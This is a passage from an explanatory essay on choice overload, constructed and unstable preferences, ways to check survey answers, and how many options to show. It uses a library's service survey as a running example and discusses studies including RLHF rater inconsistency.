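An experimenter who compared 6 services with 24 would find overload in people like the first resident and a benefit in people like the second. Another who compared 6 with 12 would find a benefit in both. All of these results would be correct. Under this formula, people are less satisfied with 24 services than with 6 whenever their satisfaction peaks below about 13. If half the town resembled the first resident and half the second, going from 6 services to 24 would raise average satisfaction by 0.78 but leave the first half worse off.

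Zhang and Xu also used the disagreements between experiments as evidence for the curve. They ordered the experiments by the average of their two list lengths and measured how much the results varied along that range. If more options were always better for some people and always worse for others, the results should not vary most in the middle. The same is true if the curve's peak stays put and only its steepness changes, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak however steep its sides are. If the peak moves, results near it can switch between harm and benefit, so they can vary most there. Zhang and Xu found the most variation in the middle and concluded that overload exists and that the curve's peak moves.

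This is an ingenious use of old data, but it is indirect. In the 2010 collection, at least, half of the long lists had between 24 and 30 options, so experiments with lists of unusual length strongly influence any pattern that depends on length. Testing several lengths in the same experiment is more direct. *Choice* (2009), an article from the Spanish business school IESE, describes experiments of this kind in which Elena Reutskaja and Robin Hogarth asked people to choose a gift box. Satisfaction was highest with 10 or 15 boxes, and lower with 6 or 30. Eastern Europeans were happier than Western Europeans with large sets, and people coped better with many boxes when the boxes differed in colour rather than shape.

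The four factors should change the curve in different ways. Zhang and Xu expect that browsing, compared with choosing, mainly flattens it, so the length of the list matters less. Familiarity with the options moves the peak to the right, so people can manage a longer list. Time pressure makes the fall steeper and probably moves the peak to the left. The library could therefore need a list of a different length if it asked the same residents at a busy entrance instead of posting the form to their homes.

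### Too few options

Experiments that offer people 6 or 30 options don't show how often people face too many in ordinary life. In Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem*, Reutskaja and colleagues report surveying 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. Each estimated how many options they had when choosing soft drinks, cars, homes, doctors, jobs and education, and how many they would ideally have.

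In 51% of cases people had fewer options than they wanted, in 14% they had more, and in 35% they had the number they wanted. Indians had too many only 5% of the time and Russians 6%. Americans, however, often reported having too many homes or soft drinks to choose from, which is a reason to be cautious about research that relies heavily on American shoppers. Having too few options was usually associated with a larger drop in satisfaction than having too many, and in some areas of life in China and Japan, having too many was not associated with any drop.

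Nobody assigned these people more or fewer doctors, so the survey cannot show that the number of options caused their dissatisfaction. People with few doctors nearby may also have worse doctors or longer waits. Someone who says they would like 30 options also hasn't had to read through them. The survey is still a useful corrective for designers who know only the jam study, because it suggests that people often want options they weren't given.

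### When giving up is sensible

Zhang and Xu's curve describes how satisfaction changes with the length of a list. Auster and Che's search model, in which people guard against their worst possible regret, could explain why people might not start reading the list at all. When the options on a long list all look alike, people may walk away because they don't know where to start, even if they fully expect the list to contain something good.

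Auster and Che show that the share of people who end up choosing something can also rise and then fall as the number of options grows. Suppose, as before, that a good service is worth ten times the effort of reading one description. Each service has a one-in-five chance of suiting a given resident, but residents do not know this. With one service on the list, 18% of residents choose it. The share who choose a service rises to 53% with six services, peaks at 56% with nine, and falls to 48% with 18. With 24, the share is zero because nobody starts reading.

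If the staff halve the effort of reading each description, 60% of residents choose something from the list of 24, compared with 62% from a list of six. Shorter descriptions therefore help nearly as much as a shorter list would, without removing anyone's favourite. These percentages are an illustration, not a forecast, because they depend on residents planning for the worst and reading until they find something suitable. Auster and Che also conclude that recommendations can help by giving people a place to start.

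### A checklist for the library

Nobody has found a formula that predicts the number of blank forms from the four factors, but the staff can still use the factors to judge whether to worry about a list of 24 and what to change first.

- How hard is the form? Twenty-four short names on a form that residents can fill in at home are fairly easy. The risk rises if each service comes with its cost, hours and location, or if residents must answer at the desk with a queue behind them. The staff control all of this and can change it without dropping a service.
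- How hard are the services to compare? Very hard, since tool lending, tax help and a recording booth have almost nothing in common. If most people would put Sunday opening well ahead of everything else, the other 23 would matter much less.
- Do residents already know what they want? Someone who works all week may have wanted Sunday opening for years and will find it on a list of any length. Most people have probably never thought about a recording booth, so the staff should expect more trouble from newcomers and occasional visitors.
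- What are residents trying to do? Most will want to finish the form quickly, because one answer among hundreds is unlikely to decide what the library adds. This raises the risk. Residents who are leafing through a brochure of ideas, with nothing to tick, could probably enjoy all 24.

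## Finding out whether people have a preference to report

The library's staff can count blank forms, but a ticked form is harder to interpret because people tick the same box for different reasons. Suppose four residents tick the recording booth. For years, Ana has wanted somewhere to record with her band, so her preference is settled. Ben likes the booth only slightly more than Sunday opening, so his preference is weak. Carla had never thought about any of the services. The previous question, about teenagers, made her think of her son, so she ticked the booth. If that question had been about working hours, she would have ticked Sunday opening, so she constructed her preference while answering. Dev has no opinion and ticked something because the form asked him to, so his answer is a non-attitude.

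The staff can safely count Ana's tick and give Ben's some weight, though less. Carla's shows a little about what she cares about, but she would have ticked something else on a different form. They can learn nothing from Dev's. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) arranges answers on a similar scale, from no signal to a strong one, and adds answers from people who misread the task. It argues that researchers should find out what kind of answers they have before working out how to combine them.

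### Answers that change at random

Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea of a non-attitude to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he published an analysis of a survey in which the same Americans answered the same political questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, about 10 in 20 would have.

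People's first answers predicted their third answers just as accurately as their second answers did. If answers had changed because people changed their minds, the first answers should have been less accurate predictors, since real changes of mind add up over time. Converse concluded that most people either had a fixed opinion or answered at random. This model fitted best for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. He estimated that fewer than 20% of people had a real opinion on it.

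If s is the share of people with fixed opinions, and everyone else guesses between two sides, the share who give the same answer twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

Agreement of 65% therefore means that 30% of people have a fixed opinion. Some guessers will look consistent too. If 20 people in 100 have fixed opinions, about 20 of the other 80 will give the same answer three times in a row by luck, so half of the people who look consistent will be guessing.

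Two interviews would also agree 65% of the time if nobody guessed and everyone had a mild leaning that they reported about 77% of the time. A third interview wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, because under either one about 47% of people should give the same answer all three times. Agreement rates alone therefore can't show whether most of the public has no opinion or everyone has a weak one.

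Converse also found that people who had brought up an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the standard question about it, so bad wording can't be the whole explanation. Loyalty to a political party was also far steadier than opinions on policy. Ana's opinion about the booth is probably more like party loyalty, and Dev's more like most people's views on who should run the power stations.

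### Choices and prices that disagree

Constructed preferences can look much steadier than guesses. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The 173 students in the first experiment chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

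The students chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) asked a higher price for the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. This contradiction is called a preference reversal.

Carelessness should produce contradictions in both directions. Yet students chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the risky one in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested the idea with a model in which p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, and students make mistakes at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. To produce these results, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but its maximum is 0.25, at p = 0.5, so random mistakes cannot be the only cause.

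Their own explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds. People making a choice have no such starting point, and the odds matter more to them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran the experiment with 14 students, one at a time, for real money. Each student went through the bets three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Six students still priced the risky bet higher every time they had chosen the safe one, and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic's later study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

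Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of an interview with a student who had chosen a safe bet over a risky one all three times he was asked. Yet he had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the risky one at 500, 650 and then 550. Someone could sell him the risky bet for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer and with neither bet.

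### Prices built on arbitrary numbers

Even a number that people know is meaningless can affect what they say a thing is worth. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, students wrote down whether they would buy it for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, and the rules gave students no reason to overstate or understate the most they would pay.

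The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Each fifth contained only about 11 people, so the exact gap is uncertain, but students with higher numbers tended to offer more for all six products. More than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they knew which they wanted more even though they didn't know what either was worth to them in dollars.

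Ariely and colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness". A person's first price can be almost anything within a wide range, and their later prices are then consistent with it. An analyst who saw only the later prices would think they came from stable preferences.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

Staff who doubt a tick might ask the resident to explain it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested how far such explanations can be trusted. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had picked it. Three times in each session, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

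Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The total rises to at most 26% if we include people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. Most explained why they preferred the face in their hand, and independent judges found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones for real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

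Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. However, they may have been too polite to mention it in the interviews as well.

The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference. Dev, for example, could probably say something sensible about young musicians if asked. But the experiment doesn't show that people had no preference between the faces, because nobody asked them to choose again from the same pair, and a few gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen.

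### Whether practice brings out real preferences

The economist Charles Plott helped bring preference reversals to economists' attention in 1979, but he drew a different conclusion from this kind of evidence. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he called his view the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have consistent underlying preferences, but need practice and a good reason to take care before their choices reflect them. On this view, an odd answer to a strange question is a mistake due to inexperience. Plott had already conceded in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that the theory of rational behaviour can fail direct tests, but he kept it because no alternative accomplished as much.

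Some of the evidence above supports him. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of their 14 students and pointed out the contradictions. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once they saw how someone could use their answers to take their points. Two refused, insisting that both answers reflected their feelings. Most of the students treated the reversal as a mistake, although the interviewers pressed them harder and harder to change.

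Ariely and colleagues tested the effects of practice and incentives more directly. They played students an unpleasant high-pitched noise and asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Before naming a price, some students considered a hypothetical offer of 10 cents and others considered one of 50 cents. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for about 60, and the gap did not close over nine rounds. In another experiment, with longer noises and ten times as much money at stake, students with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 and those with low ones asked for $3.55.

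Auctions did not remove the effect of the arbitrary number either. Everyone in a group of six to eight had seen the same number, and the people who asked for the least money were paid to listen to the noise. Bids within each group converged over time as people learned to agree with each other, but the groups that had seen a high number still bid well above those that had seen a low one.

Consistency after practice supports Plott only if people who start with different answers end up with the same one. People who remember their first answer and stick to it will be just as consistent, without having discovered a preference. In the noise experiments, people's answers did not converge. But the sessions lasted only about 25 minutes, and hardly anyone has experience of being paid to listen to a horrible noise, so answers might converge after longer practice with something familiar.

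Plott's view fits rankings better than prices. When students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk was off, their social security numbers made no detectable difference. They seem to have had a sense of how unpleasant the noise was but no idea how to put it into dollars. The library should therefore trust what residents say about which services they prefer more than what they say they would pay for them.

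### Ways to check an answer

The simplest check is to ask the same question again, after long enough for people to forget what they ticked but before many have changed their minds. Dev will probably tick something else the second time, and Ana will not. But a retest misses anything that pushes the answer the same way both times. Carla will tick the booth again if the question about teenagers is still above it. The student in the transcript would have chosen the same bet again, and he always priced the other bet higher, so only comparing his choices with his prices revealed the inconsistency.

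Rewording the question reveals some problems that a retest misses. The staff could write "recording booth" on one form and "small studio for recording music or interviews" on another. If people change their answers, the wording is partly responsible. But the two versions have to mean the same thing, and whether they do is a matter of judgement. Some residents may want a studio and have no use for a booth.

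To find out whether residents tick whatever comes first, staff can give each resident a randomly ordered list of the services and check whether a service gets more ticks when it is near the top. They need to ask each resident only once. This measures the effect across the whole group but does not identify which residents were ticking whatever came first.

Staff can also ask several questions about the same underlying wish. Someone who ticks the booth because they make music should also show some interest in borrowing instruments. A mismatch is only a hint that the person has no real preference to report, since Ana may own all the instruments she needs.

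People can give consistent answers to a different question from the one the staff had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters judging whether a chatbot's reply is "helpful". One rater might take this to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both could pass every consistency check. To find this out, someone has to ask people how they understood the question.

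The simplest check is to ask people how sure they are. Enke and Graeber (2023) did this in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, in experiments with more than 3,000 participants. After participants put a cash value on a lottery ticket, they stated how certain they were, in percent, that its true value to them lay within a $1 window around that figure. They reported some doubt in more than 80% of these decisions. In a version described on VoxEU, people give a range instead. Someone might value a 70% chance of winning $20 at exactly $13, or say that it could be worth anything from $11 to $15.

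Less certain people gave more variable answers when they saw the same problem again, so this one question can partly replace a retest. Their answers also tended towards the middle, and they treated likely and unlikely outcomes as more alike than they were. A middling score on a rating scale may therefore come from someone who is unsure rather than someone who moderately likes the thing. In a related study of choices between earlier and later payments, Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Unsure residents may similarly go along with whatever the library seems to recommend.

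But people can only report the doubts they know about. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students rated, from 1 to 4, how strongly they preferred each bet they chose. The average rating was about 3, and it was no lower for the choices they later contradicted.

### A retest for the library

Suppose the staff send the form to the same residents again two weeks later, with the services in a new random order. Under the logit choice rule, and if the two answers are independent, the chance that a resident gives the same answer twice is

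P(same answer) = sum over i of P(i)²

where P(i) is the chance of ticking service i. The table gives the result for a resident who likes Sunday opening best and all the other services equally. One version of the form offers only Sunday opening and the recording booth, and the other offers all 24 services.

| Resident's preference for Sunday opening | Odds of choosing it over any one other service | Same answer twice, 2 services | Same answer twice, 24 services |
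|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 1 to 1 | 50% | 4% |
| Weak | 3 to 1 | 63% | 5% |
| Moderate | 7.4 to 1 | 79% | 8% |
| Firm | 100 to 1 | 98% | 66% |

With 24 services on the form, a weak preference is very hard to tell from guessing. If residents filled in the form twice, their answers would match about 5% of the time with a weak preference and 4% with guessing, and the staff would need about 10,000 residents to separate those rates reliably. With two services, the rates would be 63% and 50%, and about 120 residents would be enough. Even someone with a firm preference changes their answer on the long form about a third of the time, because there are 23 other boxes to tick by mistake. A low match rate on a long list is therefore a poor reason to dismiss people's answers.

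Real residents won't like all 23 services equally. Someone torn between two favourites, and choosing only between them, will give the same answer both times in about half of cases, however long the list is. So it helps to look at which services people switched between. A resident who moves from Sunday opening to late opening on weekdays probably wants longer hours, while one who moves from tax help to tool lending may well be guessing.

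The match rate on the form with two services is ambiguous in the same way as Converse's figures. If 63% of answers match, everyone may have a weak preference, or a quarter of residents may have a fixed one while the rest guess. Asking people on the first form how sure they are would help distinguish these cases. If the answers of those who are sure nearly always match, and the answers of those who are unsure match half the time, the town is probably divided between people with an opinion and people without one.

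### Ratings used to train AI models

Ghafouri and colleagues ran checks of this kind on two datasets of human judgements used in RLHF research. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful requests to a chatbot are, from 0 to 100. The researchers found that the same person gave two very similar items scores at least 15 points apart in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

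In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had scored an identical reply to the same message more than once. One rater gave a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view.

These proportions do not apply to ratings in general, because the researchers chose the 44 cases for their large gaps. They also relied partly on their own judgement of the content. They counted a large gap in the ratings of a greeting as a non-attitude because they thought nobody could plausibly have a preference about it. But a rater might reasonably rate the same greeting lower after seeing a better one.

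The PluriHarms raters never scored an identical request twice, so the researchers compared their scores for requests that differed in wording but not in meaning. In 17% of 281 comparisons, the two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

In PluriHarms, the errors from inconsistent raters did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests.

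The study does not establish that the new verdicts are the correct ones. Someone who gives nearly everything 100 will look consistent, so removing inconsistent raters may partly mean keeping the severe ones. Taking people off a small panel will also flip some close verdicts, no matter who is removed. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models. They do show that choosing which raters to trust, which may look like routine data cleaning, can change what a model learns to treat as harmful.

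Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily avoid it by recruiting different people. The researchers said inattention did not explain all of it, since people who passed the attention checks were inconsistent too.

### Change of mind or noise

People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, but a retest counts every changed answer as an error. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish such changes from errors. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, giving eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. There were five sessions of 60 choices each, spread over up to two weeks, and the researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who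 completed at least three sessions.

Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients in a new order. On average, people changed their answers to these pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

To look beyond single answers, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session. The model estimated how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then had the models from two sessions predict choices for the same 10,000 invented pairs, and measured

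stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means the two models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. If they agree on 80% of pairs when chance would give 50%, the score is 0.6.

The researchers then split people at the median on both measures. For 55 people, answers to repeated pairs varied but their models stayed stable, probably because they found the options close. Another 49 answered the repeated pairs steadily although their models changed, which suggests they had begun to weigh the facts differently. Of the rest, 147 were steady on both measures and 153 were unsteady on both. AI models trained to predict each person's choices did worst with the people who were unsteady on both. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for them than for the people who were steady on both.

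This separates noise from real change only roughly. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so noisy answers will make the weights seem to change even when the person's values have not changed. The two measures were also strongly correlated (0.65), as they would be if noise were driving both.

The time between sessions is a better clue to whether people changed their minds, as in Converse's survey, because only real changes of mind add up over the weeks. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation between time apart and agreement was only −0.12, which suggests little lasting change over two weeks. A simpler check is to compare how often choices on the repeated pairs changed within a session and between sessions. Changes within a session are nearly all noise, so only the extra changes between sessions need another explanation.

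Even a real change can be hard to interpret. The people with the steadiest answers based their choices on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and that researchers should also ask people for their reasons. But the experiment with the swapped photographs makes it hard to be confident that people would give their real reasons.

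They also suggest telling people when their answers are inconsistent. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this, and most of their students revised an answer. The library could show a resident both of their ticks and ask which one should count, or whether they mind. Ben could then say that either would do, and it would be easy for Dev to admit that he never had a view.

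## Choosing how many options to show and which to show together

Even a resident with a settled preference, like Ana, sometimes ticks the wrong box, and mistakes become more likely as the form gets longer. But a tick on a longer form also gives more information about what the resident prefers, because they chose that service over more alternatives. A resident who picks the recording booth from 24 services probably likes it more than one who picks it from two.

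In six preregistered experiments with 10,092 American adults, *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences* (2026) found that participants underestimated how strongly the number of options affects how much someone will like the one they chose. Staff would make the same mistake if they added up ticks from forms of different lengths without adjusting for length.

### Why accuracy falls even without overload

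The best service gets a smaller share of ticks on a longer form even when residents are just as careful, as the earlier example with 24 services showed. Suppose again that one service is a unit better than the others, which are all equally good, and b is 2. Without any overload, a resident ticks the best service 88% of the time when the form offers two services and 60% of the time when it offers six. If six services also overload the resident, making their answers more random so that b falls to 1, the rate drops further, to 35%.

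| Services on the form | Best service ticked, b = 2 | Best service ticked, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 71% | 48% |
| 6 | 60% | 35% |
| 24 | 24% | 11% |

Staff cannot separate the two effects using the winning share alone, but they can using the winner's odds against a single rival. Those odds stay at 7.4 to 1 on a form of any length if b is still 2, but fall to 2.7 to 1 if b drops to 1. So staff who try out a short form and a long one should compare the ratio of ticks for Sunday opening to ticks for, say, tax help on each. If the ratio is closer to one on the long form, the answers have probably become more random. A near-duplicate of either service on the long form can also change the ratio, and the analysis would have to correct for that.

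Some extra randomness may be worth accepting if each answer narrows things down more. Suppose the staff know that one of six services is a unit better than the other five, but not which one. Information theory uses bits to measure how much they learn from an answer. One bit is what they would learn from a yes-or-no question if both answers were equally likely.

If the staff show a resident two of the six services at random, the answer gives 0.16 bits of information at b = 2, mainly because the best service is missing from two pairs in three. If they show all six, the answer gives 0.67 bits at the same b, but only 0.14 if overload cuts b to 1. Overload would have to roughly halve b before the staff would learn less from showing six services than from showing two.

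This comparison leaves out the resident's time. Someone might answer three pairs in the time it takes to read six descriptions, and three pairs yield up to 0.47 bits. The single question with six services is certain to yield more than that only if b stays above about 1.7. Even mild overload can therefore matter when residents have little patience.

### How hard a question should be

Economists have used discrete choice experiments to measure how b changes from one question to the next. Swait and Adamowicz (1996), in *The Effect of Choice Environment and Task Demands on Consumer Behavior*, measured the difficulty of each question by its entropy:

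H = − sum over i of P(i)·ln P(i)

P(i) is the chance of choosing option i, which they estimated in advance by giving every feature equal weight. Entropy is zero when one option is certain to be chosen and highest when all options are equally attractive, reaching 0.69 for two options, 1.10 for three, 1.39 for four and 1.79 for six.

Swait and Adamowicz analysed six surveys with 3,821 people, on subjects ranging from campsites and moose hunting to orange juice and consumer loans. Each person answered between 8 and 16 questions. Answers were most consistent when entropy, the measure of a question's difficulty, was about 1.0 (margin of error 0.8 to 1.2), and were more random on easier and harder questions. The researchers suggest that people put more effort into a question as it gets harder, until it is so hard that they fall back on shortcuts.

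The number of options never varied within a survey, so this is mainly evidence about difficulty. The effect also looks small. The estimates from all six surveys together imply that b was about 15% higher at the best level of difficulty than for a question with an obvious answer, and about 11% higher than for a choice between six equally attractive options. Both differences are much smaller than the halving in the library example. Some of the randomness on easy questions may also come from how difficulty was measured. A question that looks easy when every feature has equal weight may be hard for someone who cares about only one or two of them.

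Swait and Adamowicz also looked at real hunting trips by some of the same moose hunters, who knew of up to 13 sites, and found that consistency rose with entropy. The hunters who knew the most sites were probably the most experienced, so this fits the earlier finding that people who know the options well can cope with more of them.

The staff can apply the same formula to a form on which one service is a unit ahead of the rest, with b set to 2. Entropy is 0.37 with two services, 0.92 with four, 1.32 with six and 2.93 with all 24. Of these, only the form with four services has an entropy between 0.8 and 1.2. This supports showing about four services, but only loosely, because the best value depends on how Swait and Adamowicz scaled the features in their surveys, and the library's services have few features in common.

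### Experiments that varied the number of options

The environmental economists DeShazo and Fermo (2002) studied the number of options directly in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*. As the number rose, answers became less random and then more random, according to a summary in *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions* (Weng, Morrison and colleagues, 2017). In *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, Chung, Boyer and Han (2011) varied the number of options per question and the number of questions per survey, and found that answers were most consistent with five options and six questions.

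*Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates* (Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues, 2005) describes a survey about travel in Chile that varied the number of options, the number of features describing each option, the number of values each feature could take, how far apart those values were, and the number of questions. All five affected how consistent people's answers were, but none systematically affected how much money people appeared willing to pay for things like a faster journey.

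These two results fit together if complexity only makes answers more random. Analysts estimate willingness to pay by dividing the weight people give to a feature by the weight they give to cost. Both weights are estimated from choices as multiples of b, so b cancels out in the division. If overload only lowers b, it makes estimates of willingness to pay less precise without shifting them up or down.

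Survey complexity sometimes changes estimates of willingness to pay. Hensher (2004), in *Identifying the Influence of Stated Choice Design Dimensionality on Willingness to Pay*, gave car commuters in Sydney surveys of varying complexity, and the more complex ones produced higher values for saving travel time. Chung and colleagues also found that willingness to pay changed with the number of options and questions. In those surveys, complexity seems to have changed which features people attended to, which is harder to correct than random error. But *Effects of stated choice design dimensions on model estimates*, a British study that followed Hensher's method, found that complexity mattered less than expected and did not necessarily make the results worse.

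Weng and colleagues ran a larger test, asking 1,827 Australians about restoring the Macquarie Marshes, a shrinking wetland in New South Wales. Each plan listed the area of wetland, how often waterbirds would breed, the number of endangered and protected bird species, the number of jobs in irrigated farming, and a one-off charge to the household. The researchers randomly gave people one, two or three plans to consider, along with an option to change nothing, and each person answered eight questions.

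People chose the current situation 47% of the time when there was one plan, 28% with two plans and 37% with three. If people found all the plans equally attractive and the logit rule held, the 47% would imply about 31% with two plans and 23% with three. The actual share was close to this with two plans but well above it with three. Under the regularity axiom, adding a third plan should never make people more likely to reject them all, so the rise from 28% to 37% looks like overload, with people choosing the current situation as the easy way out. But the plans may also have been slightly less attractive in the version with three.

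More people also said choosing was hard when there were two plans (17%) or three (16%) than when there was one (12%). In all three versions, people became more likely to choose the current situation as they went through the eight questions.

The 2017 draft found no significant difference between the versions in what people would pay to restore the marshes. The published article, *Effects of the number of alternatives in public good discrete choice experiments* (Weng, Morrison and colleagues, 2021), reported that the version with one plan gave results that did not match the other two, and recommended offering only one plan besides the current situation. Because the conclusion changed before publication, it is a weak basis for a general rule.

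Their recommendation also rests on a theoretical argument unrelated to overload. If a government will choose between one plan and no change, nobody gains by misreporting what they want. With several plans, someone who thinks their favourite has little support may choose their second favourite instead. A resident who wants a recording booth might tick Sunday opening for the same reason.

Researchers have also asked whether a survey should offer as many options as people will have in real life. In *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, de Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues studied this for flu vaccination and bowel cancer screening. For each, they randomly divided 1,200 people between surveys with different numbers of options. They could predict overall uptake correctly with any of these numbers, provided the analysis allowed for people to differ in their preferences and in how random their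 answers were. Three options looked most promising for predicting what an individual would do, with more than 93% of predictions correct under the best model.

That result is encouraging because the library mainly needs totals for the whole town, but people may know more about vaccination than about recording booths.

In shopping, overload can start with very few options. In the Alibaba experiment, 1.6 million shoppers saw between one and four recommended products, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that searching and buying both dropped when the number rose from two to three. But a resident who has started a form has at least agreed to read something, unlike a shopper glancing at recommendations.

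Staff could also let residents decide how many services to compare. Burton and Rigby (2012), in *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, let people choose between questions with three, four or six options, and 30% chose six. These were most often the people whose earlier answers had been most consistent. A library website could offer a short version and a long one, but the two groups' answers would be hard to compare because the residents who chose the long version would differ from the rest.

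### When people change how they choose

The logit rule assumes that people give some weight to everything they know about an option. When the list is long, many people instead cross off every option that fails on one point, then compare the rest. For example, a resident might ignore every service that isn't available in the evening, even if one of the daytime services would have suited them best.

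In an experiment by the psychologist Danielle Timmermans, published in 1993, 21% of people used elimination when choosing among three options, 31% among six and 77% among nine. *Impact of choice set complexity on decoy effects* (Stanley and Wedell, 2024) compared sets of 3, 9 and 15 options and found that people used less of the information and simpler rules as the sets grew.

Elimination is a sensible way to save effort, but it can mislead an analyst. If many residents cross off everything that happens in the daytime, including tax help, an analyst using a logit model will conclude that they put little value on tax help, when they never considered it. The staff can't fix this by collecting more forms, because everyone who uses the same rule leaves out the same options. The jump in elimination between six and nine options in Timmermans's experiment is therefore a better reason to keep each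 question short than the modest changes in b that Swait and Adamowicz found.

This evidence favours showing two to five options when each has several features to read, and perhaps a few more when a name is enough, but it doesn't establish a single best number. For the library, four services at a time is a reasonable choice.

### How the other options change an answer

A short list can still distort answers, because people's choices depend on the other options shown. Suppose a library's screen offers a recording booth, Sunday opening from noon to six, and Sunday opening from noon to two. Hardly anyone who wants the library open on Sundays would prefer the shorter hours, but seeing them can make the longer hours look better and lead some people to choose those over the booth.

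*Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) defines a decoy as an option that resembles one of two competitors but is inferior to it. Researchers call a decoy's influence on people's choices the decoy effect, or attraction effect. The effect breaks the regularity axiom if adding the decoy raises the share of people who choose the option it resembles.

The decoy effect looked large and reliable for decades after researchers first reported it in 1982, but later studies have raised doubts about how widely it applies. In one series of 19 experiments, the effect mostly failed to appear when people could see or experience the qualities of realistic products directly, but it appeared when the researchers described the same qualities in numbers. A decoy can also push people towards the competitor, which *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* calls the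 repulsion effect. One explanation is that a poor option makes the one it resembles look worse.

Decoys worked better when options were shown side by side than when they were stacked vertically, across eleven studies summarised in the American Marketing Association's *Horizontal Product Displays Make the "Decoy Effect" More Powerful*. Decoys should therefore have little effect in a plain vertical list of service names without a table of hours and costs.

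People also tend to avoid options at either end of a range. If the library offered to open for two, four or six extra hours a week, the four-hour plan would gain support simply from being in the middle, which is called the compromise effect. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) pooled 142 experimental observations and found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others, but that the strength of the effect varied widely with the researchers' methods.

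The compromise effect did not appear in a field experiment with the ride-hailing company Lyft. In *Irregular Demand*, Gennaioli, List and colleagues (2026) randomly varied whether 7.2 million riders could see a premium ride and what it cost, and recorded 47 million choices. When riders could see the premium ride, more of them chose the cheapest ride and more chose not to ride at all, even though the premium ride should have made the next most expensive one look like a compromise. These shifts were larger when the premium ride cost more and when riders saw it more often.

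Gennaioli and colleagues argue that a surprisingly high price makes people think about prices in general. They also found that the effect persisted in later sessions when the premium ride was absent. Putting options on different screens may therefore not stop one option from affecting how people judge the others. If one of the library's 24 services were a new building costing millions, a resident who saw it on the first screen might judge every later service mainly by cost.

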